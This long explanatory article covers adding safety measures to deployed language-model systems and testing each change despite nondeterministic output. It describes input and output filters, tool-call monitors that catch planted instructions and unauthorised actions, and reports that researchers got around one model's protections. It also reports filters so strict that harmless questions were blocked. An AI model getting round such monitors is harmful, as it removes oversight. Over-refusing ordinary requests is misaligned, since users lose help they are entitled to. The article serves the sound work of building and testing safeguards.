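# Adding safety measures to AI systems already in use, one change at a time, and how far each change can be checked

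## What a deployed AI system is made of, and where safety measures can be added

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Chat assistants, search tools and much office software now run on such models. Their users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, tools, settings and serving software. A safety measure is a part of this system that prevents, catches or limits harmful behaviour. The system's owner can make it safer by adding or altering such a part. Adding one to a system already in use is called retrofitting.

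Owners of AI systems routinely have to change them while people are relying on them, for example because someone has found a way around a filter or a filter blocks too many legitimate questions. After each change, the owner needs to know whether the intended behaviour changed and whether everything else stayed the same. An exact comparison of before and after can settle both points for most ordinary software, but often not for language models, because an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question.

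It can be hard to know which model a test is measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers tried to measure Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in June 2026 but could not readily tell which model had answered them. Classifiers, which are smaller models that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless, screened each prompt first, and the system sent some prompts to a less capable fallback model. On one test set, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the scores were not Fable 5's own.

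### One message, from question to log

Suppose a company runs a health-advice assistant that handles 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 0.1% are harmful requests. That means 1,000 messages are requests for things like an untraceable poison, and the other 999,000 are ordinary questions, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol a six-year-old can take.

The message first reaches an **input filter**, if the system has one. In the image generator described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a monitor checks all input text and images, and generation stops if there is a policy violation. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, explains that filters are a popular addition to existing systems because the model needs no retraining, engineers can update the filter separately, and one set of filters serves many uses.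 The three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and their article argues for controls beyond filters, but their main objection is fair for a health assistant: a simple filter passes plausible but wrong medical advice because it contains no forbidden words.

Next the system joins the parent's message to its **instructions**. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a "system prompt" silently precedes the user's message, and that the model receives both as one text. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included a line against providing information that could help to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Adding a line like this is about the easiest safety measure there is, and it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). But the model receives the line with every message, so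 a sentence about poisons is also part of the input when the parent asks about paracetamol.

The next part is the **model**. Jurafsky and Martin divide its training into three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. It then trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of answers where people accepted one and rejected the other. Safety retraining adds more examples of the last two kinds, such as good refusals. This changes the model's weights, which every answer depends on.

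### Tokens, temperature and sampling

The model produces its answer in tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If u_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ is a setting, the **temperature**. The serving software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is **sampling**, adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens:

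| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely token. The chance that two separate draws agree is the sum of the squared probabilities in a column, which is about 33% at temperature 1 and 91% at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0.1, two runs would match on all of twenty tokens in a row with these same odds only about 15% of the time. Real answers match more often than that because real text has many places where one token is nearly certain, but the first token that differs changes the context for all the tokens after it.

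As the temperature approaches 0, the system always takes the most probable token ("greedy decoding"). The output is then fully repeatable if the probabilities are identical each time, but in deployed systems they can shift slightly with the way the servers do their arithmetic. Some services accept a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says only that the service makes a best effort to return the same response.

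Sampling settings can serve as a modest safety measure. Improbable tokens are individually rare but together common enough to produce strange sentences, and a lower temperature makes them rarer. However, the system's owner may not be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out of their requests, and some values return an error. Developers instead set an effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers.

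### Tools, the output filter and the log

Many assistants can also make **tool calls**, in which the model writes a request to another program, for instance to look up a drug database or to message a pharmacy. The simplest safety measure is a permission limit, such as letting the assistant read the database but not place orders. Other measures go further and check individual calls. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system that intercepts user messages, the registration of new tools, calls to tools, their results and the final responses. One of its checkers looks for hostile instructions hidden in what a tool returns. Another judges whether the user's intent supports an action that would change something. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that follow a model's reasoning and actions and stop actions that look unauthorised. The user may then have to review the action if they are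 in the ChatGPT app, but the task ends if it came from software that connects to the model directly.

An **output filter** checks the finished answer before the parent sees it. Because it uses both the question and the answer, it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Many assistants display their text while the model is still producing it, so their filters must be able to cut an answer off midway. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) places this feature among the more advanced steps for a regulated institution.

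Last, the system writes a **log**. Staff can search it afterwards for patterns of misuse, so it is also a safety measure, though a slow one. It matters even more as a record of what was running. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in such systems, points out that published documentation describes a release, while the system in use may differ from that release because of retraining, edited prompts or changes to the documents it retrieves. A log that stores the model version, the prompt and the configuration with each answer shows what was running on a given day, but not whether the answer was correct.

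### What a retrofit shares with refactoring

Programmers have long had to change software that people already depend on. One method is refactoring, which *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines as changing a program's internal structure "without changing its observable behavior". The programmer works in small steps, and the program should still run properly after each one.

Checking that a program's behaviour has stayed the same requires knowing what it was before, and for old programs often nobody knows. Michael Feathers, a programmer who writes about old code, uses characterization tests, which record what a program does before anyone edits it. In *Characterization Testing*, he takes a badly written function that seems to strip formatting tags out of text and writes a test that expects an empty value, knowing that it will probably fail. The failure message shows that the function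 returned "plain text", and he pastes that into the test as the expected result. ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes his five-step recipe, which ends with repeating the process.

Such a test does not show whether the behaviour is right. Feathers writes that once a system is in production, "in a way, it becomes its own specification." He recalls fixing a bug early in his career, only for users to complain because they had come to depend on it.

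The owner of the health assistant could follow most of this procedure by asking the system 500 typical questions and storing the answers before changing anything. The final step fails because the system can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a workable substitute. The owner reruns a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes, and checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, rather than for identical text.

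### The two claims behind each change

There is a more basic difference. Refactoring should change no behaviour at all, whereas a safety retrofit that changes no behaviour has failed. Call the system before the change the baseline and the system with the change the candidate. Since both produce varying answers, whatever the owner says about them has to concern rates:

1. **The target behaviour changed.** On the messages that the measure concerns, the candidate shows the target behaviour less often than the baseline, by at least an amount δ fixed in advance.
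2. **Nothing else did.** On every other group of messages, each property of the answers that matters occurs at the same rate as before, within a margin ε fixed in advance. On the messages that the measure concerns, the same holds for every property except the target behaviour.

R_B(g, S) and R_C(g, S) are the shares of baseline and candidate answers to a group of messages S that have property g. If h is "the answer is harmful" and T is the set of harmful requests, the first claim is R_B(h, T) − R_C(h, T) ≥ δ. The second is |R_C(g, S) − R_B(g, S)| ≤ ε for all the other combinations of g and S that matter. Taken literally, the second claim also rules out accidental improvements, but owners mostly fear a regression, which is an unintended worsening.

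The first claim concerns one property and one set of messages, so a tester knows where to look, but the second covers more than anyone could list. *And Nothing Else Changes* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) describes the same problem in formal descriptions of ordinary procedures. Those descriptions grew long and cumbersome because the standard style had no way to say that a procedure changes nothing else. For the health assistant, the second claim also covers far more messages. A change that spoils one in a thousand harmless answers spoils 999 a month, which is about the number of harmful requests that prompted the change.

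Anthropic retrofitted Fable 5 with a newly trained classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's protections. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5's filters were already strict. In June, a journalist triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts.

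A change can also aim to reduce false alarms while leaving the blocking of dangerous requests the same. Anthropic retrained its biology filter for this purpose in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. The evidence that blocking stayed the same is again less exact. The company says it verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure.

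### One change at a time, or several at once

The owner of the health assistant plans to add an output filter, then a new line in the instructions, then a round of safety retraining. Suppose all three go live on the same day and complaints rise. There are seven possible causes: any one of the additions, any pair, or all three. If they go live separately, the owner would first suspect the newest addition, either by itself or in conflict with an earlier one.

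Small steps are also easier to reverse. The owner can switch off a filter or restore an instruction's old wording within minutes, and can undo retraining by returning to the old weights, if somebody kept them and can still serve them. A step can also start with a small share of the traffic, and Zhou recommends such limited rollouts, with stopping criteria fixed beforehand. If 1% of the traffic gets the new filter, a fault can affect 10,000 messages a month instead of a million. But only about ten of those 10,000 messages will be harmful requests, so the trial provides little evidence about the first claim.

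Adding measures one at a time is slow. If each addition needs a month of testing and gradual release, the retrained model arrives after three months, and 3,000 harmful requests will have come in by then. Some dangers require a faster response. Anthropic proposes to start putting preliminary protections in place against the most severe ways around its filters as soon as it has confirmed their severity. OpenAI strengthened trained refusals, misuse detection and action monitoring together before releasing its Astra model, and delayed parts of the model's development to do so. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, but comparing two whole models cannot show which change in training produced this large gain. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

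An owner who needs to launch quickly can still get some of the advantages of small steps afterwards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a more precise filter would have meant waiting weeks or months, and then narrowed the filter while people were using the system. The health assistant's owner could also block broadly on the first day, then relax the filter one category of question at a time, comparing baseline and candidate at each step.

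## Why the same question gets different answers

A parent who asks the health assistant about paracetamol on Monday and again on Tuesday may get two different texts, although the owner changed nothing in between. This non-determinism has four sources:

- The serving software picks tokens at random on purpose.
- The answer may draw on outside data, such as search results, that have changed since the last time.
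- The company that supplies the model may have updated it without an announcement.
- The servers' arithmetic comes out slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

Each source of variation needs its own remedy. A tester who mixes them up may blame a new safety measure for a change it did not cause.

### Deliberate sampling

At any temperature above 0, a model is expected to give different answers to the same question. An owner who runs a model on its own servers can set the temperature to 0, but one who rents a model from a provider may not know its temperature. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each of five commercial models and recorded their default sampling settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them.

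Requesting temperature 0 does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call and checked which models applied it. OpenAI's own service rejects the setting for its reasoning models with an error. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting without applying it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so does Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who sees no error could easily report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary random sampling.

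### Outside data and tools

If the health assistant searches the web or a drug database, the model may receive different text when the parent asks the same question again. Anthropic illustrates tool use for developers with the question "What's the S&P 500 at today?" The model requests the price from a program, which returns a number. Today's correct answer will be wrong tomorrow, even though neither the model nor its settings have changed.

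Search results can also differ between users. The web-search option in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* accepts an approximate location, so two people in different places who ask the same question at the same moment may get different pages. Some services search the web even when a request doesn't specify it. The lottery study sent no search settings to any model, but Perplexity's Sonar retrieves web pages by default.

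The usual remedy is to store each tool's output and give the same output to both the baseline and the candidate. This works well for a single lookup but less well for a long conversation, where the candidate may make a request that the baseline never made.

### Unannounced updates

Providers sometimes change the model they serve without changing its name, in some cases as a stated policy. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI describes "chat-latest" as a name for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, promises regular updates, and recommends other models for production use. OpenAI also sells versions with a date in their names, and these should stay fixed.

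To find out how often supposedly stable models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, watched 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers for more than four months. Comparing answers would have been expensive, so they compared the probabilities behind a single token. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested one token of output, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Then they compared each 24 readings with the next 24:

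S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later readings. The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A rule this strict probably misses many small updates.

Even so, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, though the rate varied a lot between providers and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a provider swapped the model, compressed it or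 installed new hardware.

At the average rate, an owner who spends three months adding safety measures to a rented model has roughly a one-in-five chance that the model changes during that time. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents can go out of date in the same way. The model's instructions can change too. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

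Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking a model for changes every hour would cost a system's owner 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But their method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary output. It first searches for prompts on which even a tiny change in the model strongly alters the mix of answers, then repeats those prompts over time.

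A simpler precaution is to test the baseline and the candidate side by side. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, ran any two methods it compared on the same day, and used a frozen version of the model where the provider offered one. If the health assistant's owner compared today's candidate with answers stored in the spring, the result would mix the effect of the new filter with that of every update since.

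### Arithmetic that depends on server load

Answers can still differ after the owner removes all three of these sources by setting the temperature to 0, turning off tools and leaving the model unchanged. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the cause in three steps.

The starting point is rounding. Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the last two digits of 1253.4. As a result, the order of addition matters. If 1e20 stands for 1 followed by twenty zeros, then

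(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

When a computer adds 0.1 to a large enough number, the 0.1 disappears. In one test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of 0.

The order in which a model adds numbers depends on how many requests the server processes together. The model computes its scores by multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the products. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once, and the server groups requests into batches to keep the cores busy. When a batch is large, each core can add up whole lists by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one list of 1,000 numbers among four cores and then add their four subtotals. The total is the same in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding.

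He demonstrated this with one matrix multiplication, processing a row of numbers first by itself and then as one of 2,048 rows. The answers for that row should have been identical, but the largest difference between them was about 1,669. The test used very large numbers, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of errors in a real model, but it shows that including the other rows changed the result.

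Batch size, in turn, depends on load. The parent's question may share a batch with two other requests at night and with fifty at noon. The other requests affect how the server rounds, although no information leaks from one request to another. Usually this makes no visible difference, but if the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may change.

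### Why parallel threads are not the cause

Engineers had long given a different explanation, that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and each adds its result to a shared total as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short commentary on the article, Willison says he was among the many people who had believed this.

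Some GPU programs behave like this, but a model's forward pass, the whole computation from input text to token scores, typically contains no such step. Either one core does the whole sum, or the software combines the subtotals in a fixed order. He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, with parallel threads at work each time, and all the results matched to the last bit.

If threads caused the variation, an owner testing on a private server that handled one question at a time would still see it. On He's account, the same batch gives the same result, so a quiet test server can look repeatable even when the public one is not. Chauvin and colleagues saw this kind of variation in a commercial service. Over two weeks, the log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the letter "x" fluctuated around their averages, with no sampling involved.

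### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To see how much this affects whole answers, Horace He asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 of the answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

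The answers kept splitting, and by the end the most common text accounted for only 78 of the 1,000 answers. If a tester had stored that text as the expected answer, as in a characterization test, the test would have failed on 92% of the runs even though nothing had changed.

He then replaced the relevant parts of the software with **batch-invariant** code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, since removing the suspected cause stopped the variation.

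The fixed order slows the software because it sometimes leaves cores idle. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the ordinary software produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved code for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) took 42 seconds. The deterministic software had not been heavily optimized.

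### Deterministic modes in late 2026

Two widely used open-source packages for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now include this kind of code, though it is off by default in both. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. The feature supports recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and its developers have validated it on several dozen models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to make random sampling repeatable as well. Different seeds give different answers, and reusing a seed gives the same answer every time.

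The two modes do not always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran identical text through each package in different ways, for example alone and in a batch, or with the prompt in one piece and in several. They checked whether the scores for the next token matched to the last bit. These are the numbers of matches out of 784 comparisons, with two alternative versions of the attention code:

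| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Three of the four deterministic set-ups never failed on Llama, but all four failed often on Gemma. Gemma 3 is not among the models that vLLM's developers have validated, so the failures are partly a reason to check that list. A mismatch in the last bit also may not change any words in the answer. Still, an owner who switches on a deterministic mode should test it on the actual model before relying on it.

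Qin and colleagues built their own serving software, Vosti, and wrote machine-checked proofs that neither batching nor reusing stored calculations changes its scores. Its results matched on all seven models they tried. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both packages, and it runs on only one GPU.

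Slower speed is probably the main reason these modes have not become standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's mode. In a busy service, the slowdown can also affect users who did not ask for deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for it forces the whole batch through the slower code, which cut throughput by 56% in one measurement. The paper concludes that such modes are largely confined to debugging and verification.

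Engineers are working on methods that need less computation. *LLM-42* generates tokens quickly in the ordinary way, rechecks them with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that fail, so the extra work grows only with the share of traffic that needs checking. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable size, so the existing fast code always runs under the same conditions.

Most people who rent a model can't switch on a deterministic mode. The main option used to be a seed. In its 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promised "mostly deterministic" output and a "system fingerprint" identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI now marks the seed as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Its newer interface, Responses, has no seed setting, as a developer complains in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*.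 Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, warns in *Reproducible output* that answers commonly vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

Other providers make different promises about repeatability. Anthropic's developer reference lists no seed, and an earlier edition warned that its models were not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Google offers a best-effort seed, but Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* says that changing the model or settings can also change the answer. Cohere makes the strongest promise. Its *Predictable outputs* says that the same seed produces the same tokens, though model updates may invalidate the seed. So in late 2026, exact repeatability is mainly available to owners who run an open-weight model on their own machines and accept slower answers.

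### What repeatable output does not settle

Suppose the health assistant's owner does this, and the baseline now gives the same answer to the same question every time. If a stored answer changes, the owner knows that something in the system has changed, because chance can no longer explain it. The owner can also confirm that a purely technical edit, such as moving the instructions to another file, has left all 500 stored answers unchanged.

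This holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. Qin and colleagues' proofs, for example, do not cover a switch to another type of chip or another version of the compiler, the program that turns their code into instructions for the chip. Even the number of GPUs that share a model can change the output, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes this as a problem that batch-invariant code had not solved. Repeatable answers can also be bad. Qin and colleagues point out that software that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic.

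The safety measure itself causes the greater difficulty. When the owner adds a line about poisons to the instructions, all the token probabilities shift a little, even for the question about paracetamol. Somewhere in the answer, two tokens are nearly tied and the shift reverses their order, so everything after that point may read differently. Retraining has the same effect.

The owner could then find that 450 of the 500 answers have changed and still not know whether any got worse. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. If one of the texts had given a false birthplace, an exact comparison would also have marked it as different. To decide which differences matter, the owner needs a looser standard than identical text.

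The baseline and the candidate can produce identical text at temperature 0 and still behave differently for users, because the tester sees only the most likely token at each step. Suppose that at one point in an answer about doses, the baseline would give a dangerous number with probability 1% and the candidate with probability 4%. Both produce the same safe text at temperature 0. If users get answers at temperature 1, and 10,000 of them ask that question in a month, about 400 instead of 100 will get the dangerous number. To detect this difference, the tester would have to sample the answer many times at temperature 1.

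### Why a shared seed does not keep two answers aligned

Using the same seed seems to get around the problem, because both systems can then sample at temperature 1 with the same random numbers. In the simplest sampling method, the software gives each token a stretch of a scale from 0 to 1, as long as the token's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

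For the baseline, take the probabilities at temperature 1 from Jurafsky and Martin's example, "So long and thanks for". Suppose that the new instruction shifts them slightly in the candidate:

| Next token | Baseline stretch | Candidate stretch |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0 to .44 | 0 to .46 |
| the | .44 to .77 | .46 to .78 |
| your | .77 to .92 | .78 to .92 |
| that | .92 to 1 | .92 to 1 |

If the shared random number is .60, both systems choose "the". If it is .45, the baseline chooses "the" and the candidate chooses "all". The two disagree whenever the number falls between .44 and .46 or between .77 and .78, which is 3% of the time. With separate random draws, they would disagree about two times in three.

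An answer has many tokens, and two answers to the same question can diverge at any of them. If the chance of diverging is 3% at each token, the two answers will still match after 20 tokens about 54% of the time, but after 100 tokens only about 5% of the time. The chance is lower when the next token is nearly certain, but real answers are often longer than 100 tokens.

After the two systems first choose different words, the shared random numbers help little. The next number might be .30 for both, but it selects unrelated words because the systems are now continuing different sentences. If the candidate only adds "Yes" at the start, each later word in its answer uses the random number that the baseline used for the word that follows it. A seed therefore makes each system repeatable and may remove some needless differences near the start, but it cannot show which of the remaining differences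 the safety measure caused.

### Parts that still allow an exact comparison

Much of a deployed system is ordinary program code, and the old methods still work there. This code joins the instructions to the user's message, checks whether the assistant may use a tool, and sends flagged requests to the fallback model. With the same input and settings, it should do the same thing every time, so Feathers' characterization tests need no adjustment. The owner can record the full text that the model receives before and after adding a line to the instructions, then check that this line is the only difference. To test a permission limit, the owner can submit a request to order drugs and check that the code blocks it on every run.

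A filter's decisions on stored text can also be compared exactly if the filter is deterministic, as a list of forbidden words is. A classifier that scores each message and flags those above a threshold is a neural network, so rounding differences between runs can change its decision on a message whose score is very close to the threshold. Running the classifier with batch-invariant code, or with the same messages in the same batches, removes this variation.

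Suppose the owner has 100,000 stored messages. The old filter flags 300 of them, the new one flags 340, and 290 are flagged by both. The filters therefore disagree on 60 messages, of which the old filter caught 10 and the new one caught 50. Staff can read all 60 in an afternoon and judge which filter was right about each. For an output filter, the stored text has to include the assistant's answers. If the owner rewrites the model's instructions at the same time, the model will produce new answers, and the old list of decisions won't apply to them.

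## What counts as unchanged behaviour

Since even a harmless edit can reword most answers, the owner of the health assistant has to decide what should stay the same. There are five possible standards, roughly from strict to loose:

1. **Identical text.** Baseline and candidate give the same answer, word for word.
2. **The same decision.** Both answer the question, or both refuse, pass it to a person, or take the same action.
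3. **The same required properties.** Both answers meet a list of requirements, for example that the dose is correct.
4. **The same distribution of answers.** Over many runs, each possible answer comes up about equally often.
5. **The same average score.** Over many questions, both systems earn the same mean mark.

A harmful change can pass any of these tests, even the first. Suppose an update lets the assistant place orders with a pharmacy, and it now orders paracetamol whenever a parent asks about doses. The parent reads exactly the same text as before but receives an unwanted delivery. To catch this, the owner has to compare what the system does before and after the update, as well as what it writes.

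### The same decision

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for comparing the decisions of two successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. The tester estimates D on a fixed set of requests. For the two filters that disagreed on 60 of 100,000 stored messages, the estimate is 0.06%. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the new decisions may be better, but the owner can inspect the requests where the decisions changed. A successful safety measure should produce a high D on harmful requests that the baseline answered and a D near zero on ordinary questions.

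The formula treats each version's decision as fixed, but a model that samples its answers may refuse a borderline question on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose 50 of the owner's 500 test questions are borderline and the baseline refuses each of them half the time. Two runs of the baseline will disagree on about 25 questions, so D is about 5% before the owner has changed anything. The owner should first measure D between two runs of the baseline, then compare the candidate's D with it.

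The statistic also misses changes in the correctness of answers, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If the baseline gives the parent the correct dose and the candidate gives a dose ten times as high, D is zero because both answered. They recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and includes no experiment showing how well the statistic works in practice.

### Required properties

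To check the content of answers, the owner can rerun a regression suite, the fixed set of cases that Zhou recommends. For the part called a "golden set", experts write down the facts that each answer must contain, such as the permitted range of a dose, and software checks that the answer includes those facts and doesn't contradict them. Testers also plant invented patient names in the assistant's documents and check that the names never appear where they shouldn't. Paired prompts describe the same patient twice with only the ethnicity changed, and the tester looks for unjustified differences in the advice. When testers find a new way around the safety measures, they add it to the suite, so that later runs will show whether a change has made it work again.

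*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) attaches thresholds to such tests. A **production contract** states measurable requirements, a suite tests each category of risk separately, and a "compatibility gate" holds an update back for review if any category falls short. In the paper's example, at least about 95% of a coding assistant's database code must pass the tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and its code must contain no security violations. A contract for the health assistant might require a correct dose in all 200 test questions about children and a refusal of at least 99% of requests for poisons.

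In a small pilot, Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases stayed stable across models, but output in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data, varied more, and some models returned errors or empty results. A single average over all 25 prompts could have hidden these differences. The evidence is thin. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the servers, but with so few runs they cannot rule out ordinary sampling variation. They also say they set their thresholds by intuition.

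A list of requirements protects only the behaviour it covers. If the suite checks only the dose and the advice to see a doctor when a fever lasts, the candidate could meet both requirements and still add that paracetamol is safe to combine with any cold medicine. Many cold medicines contain paracetamol, so a parent who followed this advice could give a child a double dose. Automated tools can search for differences that nobody thought to list, but the owner still has to decide which matter.

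### Metamorphic tests

Golden sets are expensive because an expert has to write down what every answer should contain. A **metamorphic test** avoids this by altering a question and checking whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as expected. The parent should be told the same dose after rewording the question or making a typing error, and the system should still refuse a request for poison written in capital letters. Other alterations should change the result. For example, if a tester inserts "not" into a favourable review, a program that labels reviews as positive or negative should change its label.

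*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses such tests to compare versions. Its tool takes examples that both the old and new versions classify correctly, alters them by fixed rules, and measures how often each version then responds as it should. If this pass rate falls by more than a set threshold from the old version to the new, the tool flags a regression. The more serious kinds of regression block the release.

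The pilot covered three updates. The first retrained a model, the second replaced it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, and the third stored the weights with less precision. The tool ran nine sets of tests for each update, producing 27 reports. It flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them release-blocking. All 16 appeared in the tests with trivial alterations: extra spaces, changed capitals and typing errors. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% but lowered the pass rate for extra spaces from 69% to 45%, a regression that checking accuracy alone would have missed.

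Hossain and colleagues tested BERT-family text classifiers, which are much smaller than chat models and output a label instead of an answer, so their results apply most directly to the classifiers in a system's filters. For a chat assistant, the tester first has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes, so an assistant that gives the same wrong dose however the parent words the question passes all of them.

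### Comparing distributions without sampling

The direct way to compare two distributions of answers is to sample many answers from each system and count how often each behaviour occurs. An owner who can read the models' probabilities can instead score one stored answer under both models, which takes less computation. The software gives each model the question and the first few tokens of the stored answer, and records the probabilities for the next token. It then adds the next token of the stored answer and repeats this until the answer ends. Neither model generates any text, so there is no sampling noise.

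At each position, the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i under the baseline and the candidate, and the divergence is measured in nats. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the new instruction changed no token's probability by more than 0.02, and the divergence was about 0.0009 nats. A divergence of 0.001 nats is therefore a small shift.

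Over a whole answer, these shifts add up. The divergence between the two distributions of complete answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the baseline writes. If it is 0.001 nats per token and an answer has 500 tokens, the total K is 0.5. **Pinsker's inequality** then limits how much the probability of any behaviour A can differ between the two systems:

|P_B(A) − P_C(A)| ≤ √(K/2) = √0.25 = 0.5

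If the baseline gives a dangerous dose in one answer in 10,000, this bound would allow the candidate to give one in half of its answers. A sharper calculation for this case still allows about 39%. A real change with such a small divergence would probably do much less damage, but the measurement can't rule out these worst cases. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one in 10,000 would require K to be at most 0.00000002 nats. Spread over 500 tokens, that is probably smaller than the rounding differences on the servers.

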